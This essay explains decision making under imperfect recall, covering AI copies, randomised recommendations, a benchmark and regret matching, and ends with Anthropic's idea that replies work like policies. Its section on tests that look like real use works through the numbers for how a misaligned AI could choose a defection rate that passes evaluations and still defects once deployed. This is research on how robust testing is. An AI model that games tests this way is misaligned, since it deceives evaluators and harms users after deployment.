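A software developer knows how many copies of a program are running and what each can remember, while a person facing Newcomb's predictor can only guess whether anyone is simulating her. Tewolde and colleagues give the developer's knowledge as a reason to study imperfect recall in AI systems, since it is much harder to say what a human will forget.

Such systems can lack memory because their copies may serve different users or run on devices that are out of contact with one another. Sometimes a developer also makes a program forget on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious mistake. It then has to judge how good the driver is, but it isn't allowed to store information about them, so it has no record of them at the next mistake. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* adds the example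 of a medical system that looks for blood donors and has to delete the records of everyone it finds unsuitable.

The last reason is that a developer may test a program in a simulation that the program cannot tell from real use. If it could tell the difference, it might behave well only during tests, as the emissions software in some Volkswagen diesel cars did.

### Ten phones and an untested video

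Tewolde and colleagues imagine a system that recommends content on many people's phones. The phones act on their own for a day before they report back, and the developer wants to use that day to find out what people like. If the system always makes the same choice, every phone shows the same content and the developer learns very little, so the system should randomise.

Some invented numbers show how much. There are ten phones, and each can show either a popular video or an untested one. Finding out how people react to the untested video is worth 10, and one showing is enough. Each showing costs 1, because the user would have preferred the popular video. If each phone shows the untested video with probability *q*, the day is worth

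10 × [1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰] − 10*q*.

This is 0 if no phone shows the untested video or if they all do. The best policy is to show it with probability 0.23, which gives about 6.97. On average, 2.3 phones then show it, and the chance that none does is 8%.

A single phone cannot do better by departing from this policy. The chance that the other nine all show the popular video is 1/10, so showing the untested one has an expected gain of 10 × 1/10 = 1, which equals the loss from showing it.

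If the program can read a phone's serial number, it can do better by showing the untested video on only one chosen phone, which is worth 9. The serial numbers make the phones distinguishable, so the program no longer needs to randomise. Developers who control their devices can often use serial numbers this way, so the example matters most where privacy rules or the system's design prevent it.

### Tests that look like real use

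Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, model a test as a game with imperfect recall. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI system and deploys a second copy if the first passes. The system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer doesn't share. A misaligned system receives 1 if it defects in real use and 0 otherwise. If it cannot tell the test from real use and defects with probability *d* each time, its expected payoff is *d*(1 − *d*), which is at most 1/4. This is half the payoff in the two rooms with buttons. A system that recognised the test would comply there, defect in real use, and get 1.

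They also describe a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never defects, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially considers the assistant equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant defected 1% of the time, it would pass every test less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a clean record would be nearly conclusive evidence that the assistant was aligned. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naïve safety case because it assumes that the assistant doesn't adapt to being tested.

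An assistant that chose its policy to maximise the expected number of defections in real use would defect with probability 1/1,001 and would pass all the tests 37% of the time. If the assistant passes, the company should still assign a 27% probability to its being misaligned, and should expect about ten defections in 10,000 uses if it is. These figures assume that the tests catch every defection and that nobody stops the assistant once it is in use. Tests that look like real use therefore do restrain the assistant, but they provide much weaker evidence than the naïve calculation suggests.

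*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* includes a smaller problem in which the number of tests is random. Before each possible test, the tester runs it with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent. There are at most two tests, and an agent that acts badly in either gets 0. Once deployed, it gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. The chances of zero, one and two tests are 5/25, 4/25 and 16/25, so an agent that acts well with probability *p* expects

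(10 − 9*p*)(5 + 4*p* + 16*p*²)/25.

The first factor is the AI's payoff once deployed, and the rest is its chance of being deployed. Always acting well is worth 1, and always acting badly is worth 2. The best policy is to act well with probability 0.55, which is worth 2.43.

Yet a CDT agent that expects always to act badly has no reason to change. Under thirding, it assigns credence 1/5 to being deployed and 4/5 to being in the first test. Acting badly is therefore worth 1/5 × 10 = 2. If it acts well once, it gets 1 if it is deployed. If it is in the test, it passes and then has a 1/5 chance of escaping the second test and collecting 10, which is worth 2. Acting well once is therefore worth 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 2 = 1.8, which is less than acting badly.

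The tester gains less from the agent's better policy than one might expect, because the chance of a bad act in real use rises slightly. An agent that always acts badly reaches real use 20% of the time, so that chance is 20%. Under the best policy, the agent reaches real use 48% of the time and then acts badly 45% of the time, which makes the chance about 22%. If the tester always ran both tests, the agent's best policy would be to act well with probability 0.74, and the chance of a bad act in real use would fall to 14%.

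### A benchmark of 61 problems

A person can solve problems this small by hand, but the decision tree soon becomes too large for that when there are several kinds of test or many rounds of use. In February 2026, Emanuel Tewolde, Brian Hu Zhang and three co-authors released what they describe as the first benchmark for decision problems with imperfect recall. It has 61 problems in three families, with decision trees ranging from 86 to about 23 million points.

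Twenty of the problems are simulations like the one above. In the larger ones, the tester may try the agent in several scenarios, as one might test a self-driving car in a city, on a highway and in bad weather. The agent may act more than once after deployment. It might behave well in one scenario only to get a chance to behave badly in another.

Another 23 are detection problems, based on cases such as the search for blood donors. The agent searches a network in which suitable candidates tend to be connected to each other. It remembers the suitable ones it has found but forgets having looked at the others. The benchmark's designers compare this to playing Battleship without remembering one's misses. In a small version with four candidates, one of them suitable, and two attempts, an agent that always picks the same candidate repeats its choice after a miss and so succeeds 1/4 of the time.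 Picking at random each time succeeds 7/16 of the time, and an agent that remembered its miss would succeed 1/2 of the time.

The remaining 18 problems are random trees with random payoffs between 0 and 1. They help show whether a method works only on problems people designed for a purpose.

### How regret matching works

The benchmark compares three approaches. The first is Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best policy overall and, when it finishes, guarantees that its answer is within a small margin of the best. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so nobody expects Gurobi to be fast on large problems.

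The second is *projected gradient descent*. It calculates the slope of the expected payoff for each action, shifts the probabilities a little in the direction that raises the payoff, and then adjusts them so they add up to 1 again. Someone has to choose the step size. If it is too small, the method is slow, and if it is too large, the method can keep jumping past the best point.

The third is *regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000 and which later became part of the strongest poker programs. It does the following at every information set:

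1. Start with any policy and give each action a regret of 0.
2. Calculate the slope for each action, then average the slopes, weighting each by the probability the policy gives that action.
3. Add to each action's regret the difference between its slope and this average.
4. Make the new probabilities proportional to the regrets, counting negative regrets as 0. If no regret is positive, keep the old policy.
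5. Return to the second step.

A variant called *regret matching plus* resets any negative regret to 0 at the end of each round. For example, in the absent-minded driver problem, the driver continues at each exit with probability *p*, and the slopes are 4 − 2*p* for continuing and 4*p* for leaving.

| Round | Probability of continuing | Slope for continuing | Slope for leaving | Regret for continuing | Regret for leaving |
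|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 1.40 |

In the first round, the average slope is 2.5, so continuing gets a regret of 0.5 and leaving gets −0.5, which is set to 0. Only continuing now has a positive regret, so in the second round the driver always continues. This overshoots the best probability of 2/3, and leaving builds up a regret of 2. The next probabilities of continuing are 0.2, 0.656 and 0.664, the last of which is already close to 2/3. The steps shrink without anyone choosing a step size, because the regrets become large compared with the changes to them.

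As in the three-action game, each action's slope is proportional to what a CDT agent who uses thirding expects from it, so regret matching adds up how much better each action would have been as a one-time change. A planner who can see the whole tree, rather than the driver, runs the method beforehand and gives the resulting policy to every copy.

### Speeds and payoffs

The researchers ran each method until a one-time change of action could gain almost nothing, or until it reached a limit, usually four hours or 6,000 rounds. They started the gradient and regret methods from 12 random policies and reported the median. Selected results follow, with the payoff first and then the time.

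| Problem and size of tree | Gurobi | Projected gradient descent | Regret matching plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 13,000 | 10.38, 4 min 21 s | 10.38, 0.7 s | 10.38, 1 s |
| Simulation, 4 million | No policy | 14.01, 45 min | 14.01, 7 min |
| Detection, 2.2 million | No policy | 16.20, unfinished | 16.36, 3 h 13 min |
| Random, 35,000 | 1.00, unfinished | 0.95, 3.9 s | 0.92, 1.2 s |
| Random, 42,000 | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65, 6 min |
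| Random, 23 million | No policy | 0.94, 3 h 37 min | 0.96, 23 min |

Regret matching plus finished 55 of the 61 problems, projected gradient descent finished 44, and Gurobi finished only 17. Regret matching plus also matched or beat the other methods' payoffs on about 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for projected gradient descent. This is a good result for a method with nothing to adjust, especially since the researchers tried four step sizes for gradient descent on each problem and kept the best.

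Regret matching's advantage over gradient methods in general is less clear. AMSGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts its own steps, finished 60 problems and was the fastest method more often than any other, although it reached the best payoff less often than regret matching did. It also benefited from being tried with 27 settings on each problem, so someone with time to try many settings might still choose it.

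Little theory supported the use of regret matching on problems of this kind until Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) proved, in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, that the plus variant always approaches a CDT equilibrium, a policy that a CDT agent using thirding has no reason to change. With a single information set, halving the acceptable error multiplies their upper bound on the number of rounds needed by 16. The original version can be far slower, because an action that does badly early on may build up a large negative regret. The method then does not play that action until its regret is positive again, even if it has become the best one. Anagnostides and colleagues construct team games in which this delay grows exponentially with the number of actions.

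### What a fast method can miss

The random problems in the table show again that a CDT equilibrium may not be the best policy. On the problem with 42,000 points, regret matching plus settled at a value of 0.65, but Gurobi found a policy with a value of 0.69 even without finishing its search.

Regret matching plus has the same weakness in the small simulation problem. If it starts with a 0.5 probability of acting well, the probability jumps to 1, falls to about 0.03, and then climbs to 0.55, which is the best policy. But if it starts at 0.7, acting badly is the only action with positive regret after one round, so the method moves to always acting badly and stays there, with a payoff of 2 instead of 2.43. Gradient descent with small steps would have reached the best policy from the same start.

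*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives a more extreme example, in which an agent chooses a probability *x* and receives (*x*ᵏ − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.01 and *k* = 50, choosing *x* = 1 gives a payoff of about 98. The payoff falls as *x* rises from 0 to 0.91, so gradient descent and regret matching both end with a payoff of about 0.01 from 91% of random starting points.

Such failures seem rare in the benchmark's simulation problems, where all the gradient and regret methods reached the same payoffs. A developer can also run the methods from many starting points and keep the best policy. This takes little compute and often works, but unlike a finished run of Gurobi, it doesn't guarantee that the policy is optimal.

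### One reply to a thousand people

A chatbot's developer could ask the model to think about its replies as policies without solving a decision tree for every message. The AI company Anthropic does this in a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its language model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduced the current approach and describes the document as a crucial part of training, though Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

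Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because people with many different intentions send it messages. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be best for all of them. For example, 1,000 people might ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use its help to harm other people, and to help with other tasks even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm or the benefit to everyone else is large.

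This fits the formal model fairly well. Chance picks the sender, and everyone who sends the same message belongs to one information set, because the AI system receives the same input from all of them. Its reply therefore can't depend on who sent the message, even though the payoff of the reply does.

When the effects of the replies add up, thinking about policies leads to the same decision as thinking about one sender. Suppose there are 1,000 senders. An answer is worth 1 to each of the 999 honest ones and lets the other do harm of 5,000, so answering everyone is worth −4,001. A model that considers only the present sender, and assigns a 1/1,000 probability that they are the harmful one, values an answer at −4.001 and also refuses. Thinking about policies is still useful because it discourages the model from considering only the most likely sender.

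It matters more when the effects interact. Suppose ten of the 1,000 senders want a dangerous secret, and harm of 2,000 follows if at least one of them gets it, but no further harm if the others do too. An answer is worth 1 to each of the other 990. Refusing everyone is worth 0, and answering everyone is worth 990 − 2,000 = −1,010. But if a CDT agent expects the other copies to answer, it thinks the secret will get out whatever it does. Refusing would prevent no harm and would probably leave an honest person without an answer, so it answers too. If it expects the others to refuse, it also refuses, because answering would be worth about −19 on average. As in the charity vote, both policies are stable, although refusing is better.

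Anthropic's guidance also says Claude should weigh how much difference its action makes, for instance whether the information is freely available anyway. This is sensible if the information is in a library. But if it is available only because other copies of Claude give it out, each copy could use the others as an excuse. Claude can avoid this by asking what policy all its copies should follow.

### Replies that vary

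A language model can reply differently to identical messages because it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random. Its policy for a message is therefore a set of probabilities over replies, just as the driver's policy is a probability of continuing. Anthropic's exercise is to find the best way to respond to a context, which leaves open whether varying the reply would be better than always giving the same one.

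With the dangerous secret, variation is harmful. If the model answers half the time, the honest senders gain 495 in total, but at least one of the ten others is almost certain to get the secret. The policy is worth about −1,503, which is worse than answering everyone. A small chance of answering isn't safe either, since anyone refused can send the message again.

The phones with the untested video are the opposite case. The first showing brings all the benefit, so it helps if the copies act differently. Whether a model should vary its replies therefore depends on whether the first unusual reply does most of the good or most of the harm.

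Anthropic raises a related concern that Claude could affect society far more than one person could by nudging people towards its own views, because it talks with a very large number of them at once. A million human advisers have different biases that may partly cancel out, but a million replies from Claude could all share the same bias. Randomising the bias would restore some variety, but each person would still get a slanted answer. Anthropic instead asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and help people reason for themselves, which improves each reply as well as their combined effect.

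The formal model also treats two messages with different wording as separate information sets, although one trained model is likely to answer them in similar ways. Anthropic suggests that thinking about broad policies can help when someone divides a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. To think this way, the AI system has to consider its replies to several inputs together, as in the version of Wei Dai's procedure that compares complete policies.

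Finally, the senders may react to the policy. If people learn that a model answers a certain question, more of those who want to misuse the answer will ask it. The imagined thousand would then include more harmful senders if the model answers than if it refuses, so the model can't use the same estimate of who is asking for both policies.
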